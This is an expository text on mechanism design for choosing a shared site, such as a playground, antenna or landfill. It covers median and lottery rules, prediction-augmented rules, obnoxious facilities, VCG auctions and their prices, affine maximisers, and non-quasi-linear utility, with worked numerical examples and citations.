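If the town built at the halfway point, the house at 10 could report 20 and get the antenna built at its own location. Under the new rule, the same lie puts the antenna 10 units along the road and 10 units away from it, so the house ends up 10 units from the antenna instead of the 7.07 it would get by reporting truthfully. Any exaggeration pushes the antenna farther from the road as well as along it. In general, a house's squared distance from the antenna is the average of its squared distances from the two reported ends, and a house can only move an end farther from itself.

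The greatest distance is always √2 (about 1.41) times the minimum, compared with 2 times for rules without chance and 1.5 times for lotteries on the road itself. Nguyễn and colleagues prove that this is optimal among rules that work the same way regardless of the road's position, its direction or the unit of length. The improvement leads to worse results on other objectives. In the example, the three distances add up to 19.2, but they would add up to only 10 with a site at the median house.

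For two people on a plane, the same idea gives a lottery. The two reported locations are opposite corners of a square, and the rule picks one of the other two corners at random. Its ratio is also √2, which refutes a conjecture that the best site for two people must lie on the line between them. If people live on a plane and the facility can be placed above it, Nguyễn and colleagues obtain a ratio of √3 without a lottery.

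### Adding a prediction

A designer often has a rough idea of the best point before anyone reports, perhaps from a census or a statistical model of past choices. Agrawal and colleagues showed in 2022 how to use such a prediction without giving up strategy-proofness. As *Prediction-Augmented Mechanism Design for Weighted Facility Location* (2025) describes it, their rule adds c copies of the predicted point for every participant, then takes the coordinate-wise median of the copies and reports together. The copies act as phantom votes, so the rule stays strategy-proof as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the reports.

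Suppose the town adds two copies of the prediction to the three households' peaks. If the prediction is (1.6, 1.4), the point that minimizes total distance, the medians fall there. If the prediction is (9, 9), the playground goes to (6, 9), where the total distance is 25.8, or 1.78 times the minimum.

Researchers judge these rules by their consistency, which is the ratio when the prediction is right, and their robustness, which is the ratio when it may be arbitrarily wrong. For total distance on a plane, Barak gives the consistency of Agrawal and colleagues' rule as √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) and its robustness as √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c), where c is the number of copies per participant. With one copy for every two participants, consistency is 1.05 and robustness is 3.16. No deterministic strategy-proof rule that treats everyone alike offers a better trade-off. Barak's random rotation of the axes helps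 a little when the town trusts the prediction less. With one copy for every ten participants, it lowers consistency from 1.29 to 1.27 and robustness from 1.58 to 1.56.

To minimize the greatest distance on a line, the designer can place all n − 1 phantom votes on the predicted best site, as with the two phantoms at 24 °C. The outcome is the prediction if it lies between the outermost peaks, and otherwise the outermost peak nearest to it. A correct prediction gives the best site, and a wrong one still keeps the ratio to at most 2, the same guarantee the town would have without a prediction. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) extends such rules to trees and the plane.

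When the problem changes slightly, predictions no longer give this improvement without a weaker worst-case guarantee. If the designer may ignore a few outlying people when measuring the greatest distance, any deterministic rule that achieves a ratio below 2 with a correct prediction can be arbitrarily bad with a wrong one, according to *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025). Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for total distance when the town builds two facilities on a line and each person uses the nearer one. Any rule with a bounded worst case then has a ratio that grows in proportion to the number of people, even with a perfect prediction. Walsh's *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (2025) argues that the greatest distance alone is a poor guide to how the worst-off person fares, and designs rules that also protect the lowest utility.

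### Strong and weak feelings

All these ratios assume that a unit of distance matters equally to everyone. Suppose three households on a road have peaks at 0, 0 and 10, and that each unit of distance means a loss of 1 for the first two households and 5 for the third, perhaps because someone there uses a wheelchair. Building at the median, 0, gives a total loss of 50, all of it for the third household. Building at 10 would give a total loss of 20, with 10 for each of the first two.

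The gap has no upper limit. If the third household lost 500 per unit, the total loss would be 5,000 at the median and still 20 at 10. A lottery over the three peaks has the same problem, since it picks 0 two times out of three.

If the town knows from outside information that the third household's loss is five times as steep, it can count that household's vote five times, and the median of the seven votes is 10. But it can't rely on households to report their own weights. If the first household also claims a weight of 5, six of the eleven votes are at 0 and the median returns there. By Moulin's characterisation, without payments, no strategy-proof rule that must handle every single-peaked preference can take strength of feeling into account. To learn how strongly households feel, the town has to make strong claims cost money, as the auction does.

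### Facilities that people want far away

Median rules also rely on everyone's preferences having a peak. A household's worst site for a landfill is its own address, and sites get better for it with distance in either direction. On a road from 0 to 1, each household's favourite site is whichever end is farther from its home. Choosing the median of the reported addresses would put the landfill in the middle of the neighbourhood and give households a reason to lie about where they live.

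*Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) builds on a proof by Ibara and Nagamochi that a deterministic strategy-proof rule can have at most two possible outcomes here. Part of the intuition is that the point in the option set farthest from a household is always one of the set's two ends, so a household never picks anything in between.

The simplest such rule is a majority vote between the two ends of the road. The town counts the households on each half and builds at the end farther from the larger group. Suppose five households live at 0 and five just past the middle, and the town's tie-breaking rule picks 0. The households' distances from the landfill, which the town now wants to be large, add up to about 2.5, compared with about 7.5 if the town built at the other end. This factor of three is the worst case for total distance, and no deterministic strategy-proof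 rule guarantees better.

A lottery whose odds depend on the size of the two groups lowers the factor to 1.5. In the tied example it gives each end an even chance, for an expected total of 5. Deterministic rules, however, guarantee nothing about how far the landfill is from the closest household. If nine households live at 1 and one at 0, the majority vote puts the landfill at 0, right next to the lone household, although a site in the middle would be half the road's length from every household.

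Suppose some people want a factory nearby and others want it far away. According to the survey by Chan and colleagues, if the town knows where everybody lives and has to ask only whether they want the factory near or far, a strategy-proof rule can find the site with the greatest total utility. If the town also has to ask where they live, the best strategy-proof rule that doesn't use randomness may reach only a third of that total.

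## The auction: bidding with a utility function and paying for influence

A town that can charge money has an alternative to medians. It can ask each household for its whole valuation function, build at the point with the greatest total value, and charge each household for the harm its report does to the others. This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It is strategy-proof for valuations of any form, including those with two peaks, for which every voting rule without a dictator can reward lying.

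The organiser announces the location space D and then takes four steps.

1. Each participant i submits a function b_i that gives a money value for every point in D. An honest participant submits the true valuation v_i.
2. The organiser adds up all the functions and chooses the point x* where the sum is largest.
3. For each participant i, the organiser leaves out b_i and finds the point y_i that is best for everybody else.
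4. Participant i pays the others' total value at y_i minus their total value at x*.

The price is never negative, because no point is better for the others than y_i. It is zero if the others are just as happy with x* as with y_i. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms*, state the same rule in terms of costs. They note that the organiser has to find the best point once for the whole group and once more with each member left out, which means four searches for three households and 101 for a hundred.

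### The playground, with prices

With squared losses and honest reports, the playground goes to (2, 3), the average of the three peaks. To find C's price, the town works out where A and B would build without C. Their best site is (3, 0), halfway between their peaks, where they lose 9 each. At (2, 3), A loses 13 and B loses 25, which is 20 more in total than at (3, 0), so C pays 20.

| Household | Best site for the other two | Their loss there | Their loss at (2, 3) | Price |
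|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4.5) | 58.5 | 65 | 6.5 |
| B | (0, 4.5) | 40.5 | 53 | 12.5 |
| C | (3, 0) | 18 | 38 | 20 |

The total loss, counting both the price and the distance, is 19.5 for A, 37.5 for B and 60 for C. Every household still does better than if the town picked one of the three peaks at random, which would give them average losses of 39, 51 and 66.

C no longer gains by lying. It can still pull the playground to its true peak, (0, 9), by reporting a peak at (−6, 27). But A and B then lose 81 and 117, a total of 198, compared with a total of 18 at the site that is best for the two of them, so C pays the difference of 180. If C reports truthfully, it loses only 60, with 40 from distance and 20 from the payment.

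### Why nobody gains by lying

Participant i's final utility is the value of the chosen point minus the price:

v_i(x*) + (the others' reported value at x*) − (the others' reported value at y_i)

The last term depends only on what the others report, so i cannot change it. The first two terms add up to the group's total welfare at x*, using i's true valuation and the others' reported ones. Participant i can change this sum only by moving x*, and wants x* to be the point where the sum is largest. The organiser chooses the point that maximises b_i plus the others' reports. If b_i is i's true valuation, the organiser is maximising the same sum, so no other report can give i a better result.

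The proof holds whether or not the others are honest, and for functions of any shape in any number of dimensions. It does assume quasi-linear utility, since it subtracts money from value. The organiser could replace the last term with any other amount that i cannot influence, but the amount in step 4 is the usual choice.

The proof also shows that a bidder who lies bears the whole resulting fall in total welfare, as calculated from the others' reports. C's lie raises the group's total loss from 78 to 198 and C's own cost from 60 to 180, an increase of 120 in each case.

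In a vote, C's option set contains only the points that C's report can bring about. The auction works more like a price list. C can bring about any point on the plane, at a price that A's and B's reports determine.

| Site | Peak C must report to get it | C's loss from distance | C's price | C's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| (2, 3) | (0, 9) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
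| (1, 6) | (−3, 18) | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| (0, 9) | (−6, 27) | 0 | 180 | 180 |

C's report picks a row but does not change any of the prices. A and B have their own price lists, different from C's, but (2, 3) is also the cheapest choice for each of them. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) builds its version around the property that people who choose separately, each with a different price schedule, all ask for the same outcome.

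### Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

The three economists the mechanism is named after were working on different problems. The earliest version is in Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which deals with markets that have too few buyers or sellers for competition to work. Vickrey imagined a public agency that collects everyone's supply and demand schedules and works out the quantities to trade. For each unit, a seller receives the price that would have resulted if that seller had supplied nothing beyond that unit. A seller's payments therefore depend on the other traders' schedules, and misreporting brings no gain. But the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey thought it highly doubtful that anyone could justify running the full scheme.

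He had more hope for the sale of a single object. Buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This is the VCG mechanism applied to who gets the object. If the bids are 10, 7 and 4, the top bidder pays 7, because without that bidder the others would have got a value of 7, and now they get nothing.

Clarke was trying to solve the problem that people understate how much they want shared goods, such as parks, and let others pay for them. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) recounts that Paul Samuelson discouraged work on the subject in 1954 by arguing that anybody could gain by departing from the rules. In Clarke's system, the government first assigns everyone a share of the cost. People then report how much they would pay for each additional unit. Each person's charge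 depends on how far their report moves the outcome from what the others' reports and that person's assigned share would have produced.

Groves came to the idea from the management of large firms. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), the head of a company must make a decision that affects every division, using information that only the division managers have. A manager who cares only about their own division may send false information. Groves's solution is for the head to pay each manager the expected profits of all the other divisions, minus a constant. Each manager's income then rises and falls with the profits of the whole company, just as C's final utility follows the welfare of all three households.

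Groves had presented an earlier version at a congress in Cambridge in September 1970, before Clarke's paper appeared. He and Martin Loeb then proposed the same mechanism as Clarke for public decisions in the 1974 working paper *Incentives and Public Inputs*. According to Tideman and Plassmann, Groves and Loeb did not know of Clarke's work. Researchers did not connect the two lines of work with each other and with Vickrey's until 1975.

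### The price formula for squared losses

When every loss is a squared distance, the town can calculate the prices without searching. Let m be the average of the other participants' peaks, and let d be the distance from participant i's reported peak to the chosen point x*.

1. The others' total loss at any point equals their total loss at m plus (n − 1) times the squared distance from that point to m. Participant i's price is therefore (n − 1) times the squared distance from m to x*.
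2. The chosen point x* is the average of all n peaks, so it lies on the straight line from m to i's peak, one n-th of the way along. The distance from m to x* is therefore d/(n − 1).
3. The price is (n − 1) × (d/(n − 1))², which equals d²/(n − 1).

Each participant pays the squared distance from their reported peak to the chosen point, divided by the number of other participants. For the three households this gives 13/2, 25/2 and 40/2, as before. The formula holds in any number of dimensions, so it would also work for a fund with ten assets, as long as the average of the reported peaks is a possible mix.

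Individual payments fall quickly as the group grows. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms*, a set of university notes, gives an example in which three friends who want 20, 40 and 60 guests choose the size of a party. Each loses half the squared difference between the actual number and their favourite. The party has 40 guests, and the friends pay 100, 0 and 100. With 21 people, seven of each type, the party still has 40 guests, but those who wanted 20 or 60 pay only 10 each. Wagner and Meir find that VCG payments also shrink in proportion to 1/n when n voters split a public budget.

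The penalty for lying also shrinks as the group grows. A participant who reports a peak off by a distance e moves the average by e/n, which raises the total loss by e²/n. In a group of a hundred, the penalty for a report that is 5 units off is only 0.25. This is convenient for people who make honest mistakes, but it also gives participants little reason to think carefully about their reports. Clarke acknowledged this problem and expected people to join groups that would work out their preferences for them.

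Some sites may cost more to build on than others. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* gives every participant a fixed share of the cost and asks for valuations that already subtract it. Suppose A and B live on a street that runs from west to east, and a playground north of the street needs a path that costs 12 per unit of length. Each of the three households then has a share of 4 per unit, and the best site moves from (2, 3) to (2, 1). A and B still pay prices of 6.5 and 12.5, but C's price falls from 20 to 12. Without C, A and B would build at (3, 0), where they lose 18 and need no path. At (2, 1) they lose 22 in distance and 8 in path shares, a total of 30, so C pays the difference of 12. Each household also pays its share of 4 towards the path, and these shares cover the path's cost of 12. The town has to fix the shares before anyone reports, because a share that depended on the reports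 would give households a new reason to lie.

### A credible report of how strongly people care

Unlike a median rule, the auction accounts for how much people mind distance. On the road with households at 0, 0 and 10, where the third household loses 5 for every unit of distance and the others lose 1, the auction picks 10 instead of the median, 0. Without the third household, the playground would be at 0 and the other two would lose nothing. With it at 10, they lose 10 each, so the third household pays 20, which is less than the 50 it would lose with a playground at 0. The first two pay nothing, because the playground would still be at 10 if either one were absent.

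The payment discourages the third household from exaggerating its loss. If the household claims to lose more than 2 per unit, the site moves 10 units and the household pays 20, however large the claim. The move is worth 20 to the household only if it really loses at least 2 per unit. If it lost 1 per unit and claimed 5, it would pay 20 to avoid a loss of 10.

The first household cannot profit from copying the strong claim either. If it claims to lose 5 per unit, the site moves back to 0, as it did when the town weighted votes, and the household saves 10 in distance. But the other two households together then lose 50 instead of 10, so it has to pay 40.

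Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare majority voting with the VCG mechanism for deciding whether to carry out a project. If one person gains 5 from the project and four others lose 1 each, a majority would reject it. Under the VCG mechanism the project goes ahead, and the person who gains pays 4.

People pay for their influence on the outcome, which may have little to do with how much they benefit. If a second household with equally strong feelings moved in at 10, neither would pay anything, because the other's report would be enough to keep the site there. Osborne and Rubinstein use this to show a weakness of the auction. Two wealthy people are each willing to pay 100 for a project, and 99 poor people are each willing to pay 1 to stop it, although the project would hurt them badly. The project goes ahead and the wealthy pay nothing. The auction gives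 credible information about what people would pay, but a low bid can come from a small loss or from a small income.

Some lies are also free. If the first household on the road claims to lose 3 per unit instead of 1, the site stays at 10 and the first household still pays nothing, but the third household pays 40 instead of 20. Vickrey noticed a similar problem in his trading scheme. Traders could misstate the parts of their schedules that they did not expect to matter, which would improve the terms for others on their side of the market without hurting themselves. The first household's lie carries some risk, because if the third household turned out to lose only 3.5 per unit, the site would move to 0 and the first household would pay 25 to avoid a loss of 10.

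### When the auction works like a vote

If the participants' preferred locations lie on a line and everyone loses the same amount per unit of distance from their own, the auction chooses the median preferred location, because it minimises the total distance. With an odd number of participants, nobody pays.

In the office where the workers want 23, 25 and 26 °C, the auction sets the room to 25 °C. Without the worker who wants 23 °C, any temperature from 25 to 26 °C would be equally good for the other two combined. They lose nothing by having 25 °C, so that worker pays nothing. The other two workers also pay nothing, because the range would be 23 to 25 °C without the one who wants 26 °C, and 23 to 26 °C without the one who wants 25 °C. In general, removing one person from an odd group leaves an even group, for which every point between the two middle peaks is equally good. The old median always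 lies in that range, so nobody pays.

The argument also works for a road network without loops. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) describes how to find a median in such a network by starting anywhere and moving into any branch that contains more than half of the people, until there is no such branch. If the number of people is odd, then when any one person leaves, no branch from the final point holds more than half of those who remain. That point is therefore still a best location, and nobody pays.

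With an even number of people, somebody usually has to pay. If two households live at 0 and 10 and each loses 1 per unit, every site between them has a total loss of 10, and the organiser's tie-breaking rule decides:

| Site | Loss and price of the household at 0 | Loss and price of the household at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 10 | 10 + 0 |
| 5 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| 10 | 10 + 0 | 0 + 10 |

Both households end up 10 worse off than if the playground had been free and next door, whichever site the organiser picks.

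On a plane, a group has to pay even if it has an odd number of members. If the loss is plain distance, the auction puts the three households' playground at about (1.6, 1.4), where the total distance is 14.51. A pays 1.54, B pays 0.88 and C pays 0.78. A pays the most, despite living nearest to the playground, because any site on the straight line between B and C would minimize their total distance, and A pulls the site away from that line. The coordinate-wise median charges nothing and puts the playground at (0, 0), where the total distance is 15. The households would therefore pay 3.20 in total to save 0.49 in distance, which is a poor bargain unless the money does some good elsewhere.

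### Ties, and spaces without a best point

In every VCG auction, as in the table for the two households, each participant's final utility is the greatest possible total welfare minus a term they can't influence, so it is the same at every best point. Ties therefore give no one a reason to lie. Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024) note in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* that any rule for choosing among the best points will do.

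A vote that builds at the midpoint without payments rewards the household at 10 for reporting 20. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (2015) avoids this by choosing the median closest to a point that does not depend on the reports. In the auction, the household at 10 gains nothing by reporting 20, because its price rises from 5 to 10 as its distance falls from 5 to 0. The organiser should still announce a tie-breaking rule in advance, because it determines who gets the better site and who pays less.

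Sometimes there is no best point. One always exists if the valuations are continuous and D is closed and bounded, meaning that D includes its edges and doesn't go on forever. If the rules of a fund require it to hold more than 0% in bonds and all the managers want as few bonds as possible, any mix would be better with half as many bonds. Allowing exactly 0% solves the problem. A jump in a valuation can also leave no best point, as when a household wants a bus stop as close as possible to its front door but not right in front of it.

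These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With squared losses, an infinite plane has a best point because sites far away are bad for everyone. Even when a best point exists, a price can still be infinite. In the case of the noisy workshop, A gains the squared distance from home while B and C lose theirs, and the best site is (6, 9). Without C, however, A and B would together gain 12 for every unit the workshop moved east, with no limit, so C's price would be infinite. Kinoshita and colleagues point out that the organiser can set a price using the highest total value the others could approach, even if no point reaches it, but here there is no such value.

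A map with edges makes the prices finite, but they then depend on where the edges are:

| Map coordinates | Site | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | (6, 9) | 58.5 | 0 | 36 |
| 0 to 20 | (6, 9) | 58.5 | 198 | 168 |

On the larger map, A and C would have put the workshop much farther north without B, so B pays 198 for a site that was already the best one on the smaller map. The town has to set the boundaries before it collects any reports. If it drew the map to fit the reports, households could influence a term in their price that the proof assumes they cannot change. *Paying for Space* (2026), which uses VCG payments to keep moving agents from colliding, likewise guarantees that honesty is best only if the set of possible outcomes does not depend on the reports.

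## Which other pricing rules are strategy-proof, and what they assume about money

The town may want to charge less than the VCG auction does, recover the cost of building, or favour certain households or sites. How much it can change the auction without giving anyone a reason to lie depends on what it already knows about the households' valuations, including how much they mind paying.

### Other prices for the same site

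Suppose the town still wants to build at the point with the greatest total value. It can add to C's price, or subtract from it, any amount that C's report does not affect, such as a flat rebate or one that depends on the peaks of A and B. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that no other changes to the price keep the auction strategy-proof if the possible valuations are smoothly connected, meaning that any valuation a participant might hold can change gradually into any other without passing through one that the town has ruled out. In the original playground example, (0, 9) must therefore cost C 160 more than (2, 3), which is the difference between their VCG prices of 180 and 20.

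The condition holds if the valuations can be any continuous functions, and still holds if the town knows they are concave (their graphs never curve upwards) or even quadratic. Holmström considered this a negative result, because VCG payments generally don't add up to zero, and narrowing the set of valuations rarely produces a scheme whose payments do.

The theorem holds because a small lie hurts C very little. If C reports a peak e units off, the total loss rises by e²/3, and the VCG price passes this increase on to C. If the town added a charge that fell by 0.1 for every unit that C's reported peak moved east, C could report a peak 0.15 units too far east, saving 0.015 and losing only 0.0075. With a gentler slope, C would still gain from a smaller lie, so the extra charge has to be the same whatever peak C reports.

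The argument fails if even a small lie causes a large loss, and Holmström constructs an exception using valuations with a kink. For a simpler example, suppose the town knows that one household on a road loses exactly 5 for every unit between the site and its peak, while another lives at 0 and loses 1 per unit. The best site is always the first household's peak, and the VCG price is 1 for every unit between that peak and 0. But the town could also let the first household choose for free, or charge it 3 per unit, and the household would still name its true peak because it would lose 5 for every unit the site moved away. If the town doesn't know how strongly the household feels, and the household might not mind distance at all, only the VCG price of 1 per unit works.

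### Rules that choose a different site

The town may also want something other than the greatest total value. An affine maximiser chooses the point x that maximises

w₁·v₁(x) + … + wₙ·vₙ(x) + f(x)

The weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed nonnegative numbers, at least one of them positive, and the designer chooses f, a function of the point, in advance. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts showed that every strategy-proof rule with payments is an affine maximiser if there is a finite list of at least three possible outcomes and participants may attach any values to them.

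Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012) point out in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* that if households could value the infinitely many points on a map in any way, some reports would leave no best point. They therefore assume conditions that guarantee a best point, which for a map are continuous valuations and a closed and bounded location space. Under these conditions, every strategy-proof rule with at least three points in its range is again an affine maximiser. The same is true if valuations are smooth.

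The proof compares the margins by which households prefer one point to another.

1. Suppose the rule picks x for one set of reports and y for another. At least one household must then prefer x to y at least as strongly in the first set as in the second. If none did, each household could have a valuation with tall hills at x and y, like that of the parent with children at two schools, and with the heights set so that x gains on every other point compared with the first set and y gains on every other point compared with the second. Switching the households to these valuations one at a time could not move the outcome away from x in the first case or from y in the second. But both cases end with the same reports, so the rule would have to pick two points at once.
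2. Now take a third point z. If certain margins are enough for x to beat y, and others are enough for y to beat z, then their sums are enough for x to beat z. This makes the boundary between winning and losing flat, with the same slope for every pair of points. The slope gives the weights, and the position of the boundary for each pair gives the difference in f.

Roberts also claimed the converse, that every affine maximiser is strategy-proof for some payments, but Carbajal and colleagues give a counterexample with two participants. Their rule picks participant 1's favourite point and breaks ties by choosing the one participant 2 likes least. This is an affine maximiser with weights 1 and 0, but no payments make it strategy-proof.

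Suppose participant 1 is equally happy with sites p and q. If participant 2 values p at 10 more than q, the rule picks q, so participant 2 will be honest only if p costs at least 10 more than q. If participant 2 values q at 10 more than p, the rule picks p, so participant 2 will be honest only if q costs at least 10 more than p. Participant 2's prices can depend only on participant 1's report, which is the same in both cases, so the same prices would have to meet both conditions, which is impossible.

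Carbajal and colleagues correct the theorem by adding a condition on ties. Participants with a weight of zero may influence which of the tied points wins, but only through a rule that is itself strategy-proof. They call rules that meet this condition lexicographic affine maximisers. If every participant has a positive weight, any way of breaking ties keeps the rule strategy-proof.

### Weights, building costs and protected land

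The weights and the function f are the designer's real choices. The price of a participant i with a positive weight is

(1/wᵢ) × [the highest possible score without i − the score of the chosen point without i]

where a point's score without i is the weighted sum of everyone else's valuations plus f. A participant with a weight of zero pays nothing.

Suppose the town gives C a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. The playground moves from (2, 3) to (1.5, 4.5), where A and B lose 63 in total, compared with 18 at the site that is best for the two of them. C pays half the difference, 22.5. In the unweighted auction, C could have had the same site for 45, so the weight of 2 gives C a 50% discount. The total loss of A, B and C rises from 78 to 85.5.

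A town might use weights to offset differences in income. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, giving each of the 99 poor opponents a weight of 2.1 would bring their weighted total to 207.9, more than the 200 that the two wealthy supporters offer, so the project would not go ahead. As with a weighted median, the town has to take the weights from an outside source, such as tax records.

The function f can stand for the cost of building. In the earlier example with a path that costs 12 per unit of distance north of the street, each household added a share of 4 per unit to its own losses. The town can instead leave these shares out of the households' reports and set f to minus the full cost of the path. The site is still (2, 1), but the prices differ. C's price rises from 12 to 16 because it now reflects the full path cost of 12 at (2, 1) rather than only the 8 that A and B would pay in shares.

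| Household | Price without a path cost | Price plus share of 4 for the path | Price with the path cost in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 12.5 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 39 | 43 | 27 |

A pays much less when f includes the cost of the path, because A's report shortens the path. Without A, the others would build at (3, 1.5) and need a path that costs 18. A's report makes the others 8.5 worse off but saves 6 on the path, so A pays 2.5.

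Including the path's cost in f means that the cost affects which site is chosen, but the households' payments may not cover it. If all three households had their peak at (0, 9), the playground would go to (0, 7) and the path would cost 84. Removing any one household would move the site only to (0, 6), so each would pay 2, and the town would have to pay the other 78. If the town uses shares, the households pay the full cost of the path.

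Protected land works the same way. Suppose a pond has a radius of 1 and is centred on (2, 3), and the town sets a penalty of 10 for building on it. Moving the playground to the bank raises the total loss by 3, which is less than the penalty, so the playground goes on the bank. If the radius were 2, moving it would raise the loss by 12, and the town would fill in the pond instead. A town that would never fill in the pond should remove it from the location space before anyone reports.

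Carbajal and colleagues describe a similar use in pollution control. A regulator divides emission rights among firms that each know their own clean-up costs, and adds its own estimate of the damage that total pollution does to society. Wagner and Meir add a function f to their budgeting rule that can favour last year's budget or a split the designer considers fair. Their example of a fair split makes the benefits of the spending categories as equal as possible, which limits how much better off one voter can be than another. Because f cannot depend on the votes, the split has to limit this gap for every combination of voters that might turn up.

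### Why median rules are still possible

The median rule is strategy-proof but isn't an affine maximiser. On the road with households at 0, 0 and 10, an affine maximiser that gives the third household a positive weight would move the site if that household's losses became steep enough. One that gives it zero weight would never let it affect the site, except perhaps in a tie. The median rule fits neither case, because it keeps the site at 0 however steep the third household's losses are, yet that household's report can still matter. If the first household's peak were at 7, the median would be 7 with the third household's peak at 10, and 0 with the third household's peak at 0.

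The median rule doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof relies on valuations that are high near two or three chosen points and low everywhere else. Single-peaked preferences rule these out, since a household can't like both ends of a road and hate the middle. If the town can't exclude households with such valuations, the median rule is no longer guaranteed to be strategy-proof and the theorem applies.

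Restricting the possible preferences also allows strategy-proof rules that nobody would want. Carbajal and colleagues give an example with four options in which the designer knows that neither participant prefers option w to any other. Their rule usually picks the option with the greatest total value but picks w for some reports, and suitable payments still make honest reporting each participant's best strategy. They could not determine how far the theorem extends to sets of valuations smaller than the set of all continuous ones. It is therefore an open question how many unusual rules become available to a town that knows, for example, only that its households' preferences are concave.

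### When the value of money changes

All these rules assume quasi-linear utility, in which a payment of 10 lowers a participant's utility by the same amount whatever else happens. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) find that the important property for strategy-proof rules is a weaker one, which they call "parallel". A participant is parallel if the extra amount they would pay to get one option instead of another doesn't depend on the other option's price.

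Someone who values site a at 100 and site b at 60 will pay up to 40 more for a, whether b is free or costs 30. Their preferences are parallel because this difference stays the same at any price. They are still parallel if each unit of money matters more to the person as their bill grows, as long as how much it matters depends only on how well off they are overall. People can also differ in how much they care about money. Ma and colleagues show that weighted VCG rules remain strategy-proof for all participants with parallel preferences if the organiser adds up how much each would pay to avoid their worst option, instead of their values.

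Suppose a family has savings of 100 and would give up half of whatever money it has left to get site a instead of site b. A third site, c, would be far worse for the family than either.

| Price of b | Money left with b | Most the family would pay for a | Extra for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

This family's preferences are not parallel, because the extra amount it would pay for b over a falls from 50 to 30 as b becomes more expensive. A neighbour in the same auction has quasi-linear utility and values b at 40 more than a. The prices the family faces depend on the neighbour's report.

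| Neighbour's values for a, b and c | Family's prices for a, b and c | Family's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 0 | 40, 0, 40 | a |
| 0, 40, 80 | 80, 40, 0 | b |

In both cases a costs the family 40 more than b, but in the second case the family is already paying 40 for b and would add only 30 to get a. The neighbour's prices depend only on the family's report, so the price difference between a and b is the same for the neighbour in both cases. The neighbour must then make the same choice between a and b both times, unless the price difference is exactly 40. Even then, the neighbour could value b at 41 more than a, and the same problem would arise. Since the family's choice changes and the neighbour's doesn't, the rule can't satisfy both, and one of them has a reason to lie.

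Ma and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose there are at least three options, each participant might have any quasi-linear utility, and all but one of them might also have at least one utility function that isn't parallel. Then fixed-price dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that don't use chance, can choose every option, never pay anyone, and never leave an honest participant worse off than if they had got their worst option for free. In a fixed-price dictatorship, one participant picks an option at prices that nobody's report can change. If the designer knows that two participants are parallel, an auction that counts only their reports also works.

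Dropping the conditions on losses and subsidies doesn't help much. Suppose participants can dislike paying at either of two rates, and the rate can differ between options. Then every strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance and can choose every option is a fixed-price dictatorship, even if the two rates are almost identical and the designer knows both. But if there are only two options, every participant is parallel, so a town that has narrowed its choice to two sites can use the auction without this problem.

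The theorem covers only a finite list of options. Moreno and Moscoso's similar result has no such limit and allows the taste for money to vary more freely. Neither result measures how much a participant could gain by lying. If the family had savings of 10,000 and would pay 50 to get option a instead of a free option b, it would still pay 49.80 extra for a if b cost 40. Quasi-linear utility is a good approximation when prices are small compared with people's savings, but a poor one when a household might have to borrow to pay.

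### Dividing a budget when the designer knows how taxes hurt

A designer who knows enough about how payments reduce voters' satisfaction can correct for the effect. Wagner and Meir do this in a model where voters choose how to split a public budget and how much tax everyone should pay into it. Each voter's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the benefits from each kind of spending, minus a coefficient times the pain of paying. The designer knows how benefits grow with spending and how pain grows with payment, and assumes both are the same for everyone. Only the weights and the coefficients are private.

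Voters report only their favourite split and tax. At a voter's favourite, a slightly higher tax would hurt them exactly as much as the extra spending would help, so the organiser can work out the weights and the coefficient. *Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, a shorter version of the paper, gives an example with three voters and two public goods, where benefits grow with the logarithm of spending and the pain of paying grows with the square root of the payment.

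| | Share for good 1 | Share for good 2 | Tax per person | Money coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 70% | 30% | 6.25 | 0.8 |
| Voter 2 | 0% | 100% | 2.37 | 1.3 |
| Voter 3 | 50% | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Chosen budget | 40% | 60% | 3.75 | 1.03 (average) |

The budget with the greatest total satisfaction is the favourite of an imaginary voter with the average weights and coefficient. Each voter also pays an individual bill on top of the tax. The organiser calculates the ordinary VCG price in units of satisfaction, then finds the payment that would lower the voter's satisfaction by that amount. Voter 1's report lowers the other two voters' total satisfaction by 0.123 units, and a bill of 0.62 on top of the tax of 3.75 lowers voter 1's satisfaction by the same amount. The ballot has to ask about the tax because the organiser would not otherwise know how much a bill lowers a voter's satisfaction.

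Wagner and Meir conclude that voters always do best by reporting honestly, but they overlook that the organiser converts the price into money using the coefficient that the voter reports. Voters who exaggerate how much they mind paying therefore get a smaller bill. If voter 1 asks for a tax of 4 instead of 6.25, the organiser infers a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.8. The tax falls to 3.31 and the bill to 0.39. Voter 1 would have preferred a higher tax but saves enough on the bill to be better off overall, by the equivalent of about 0.05.

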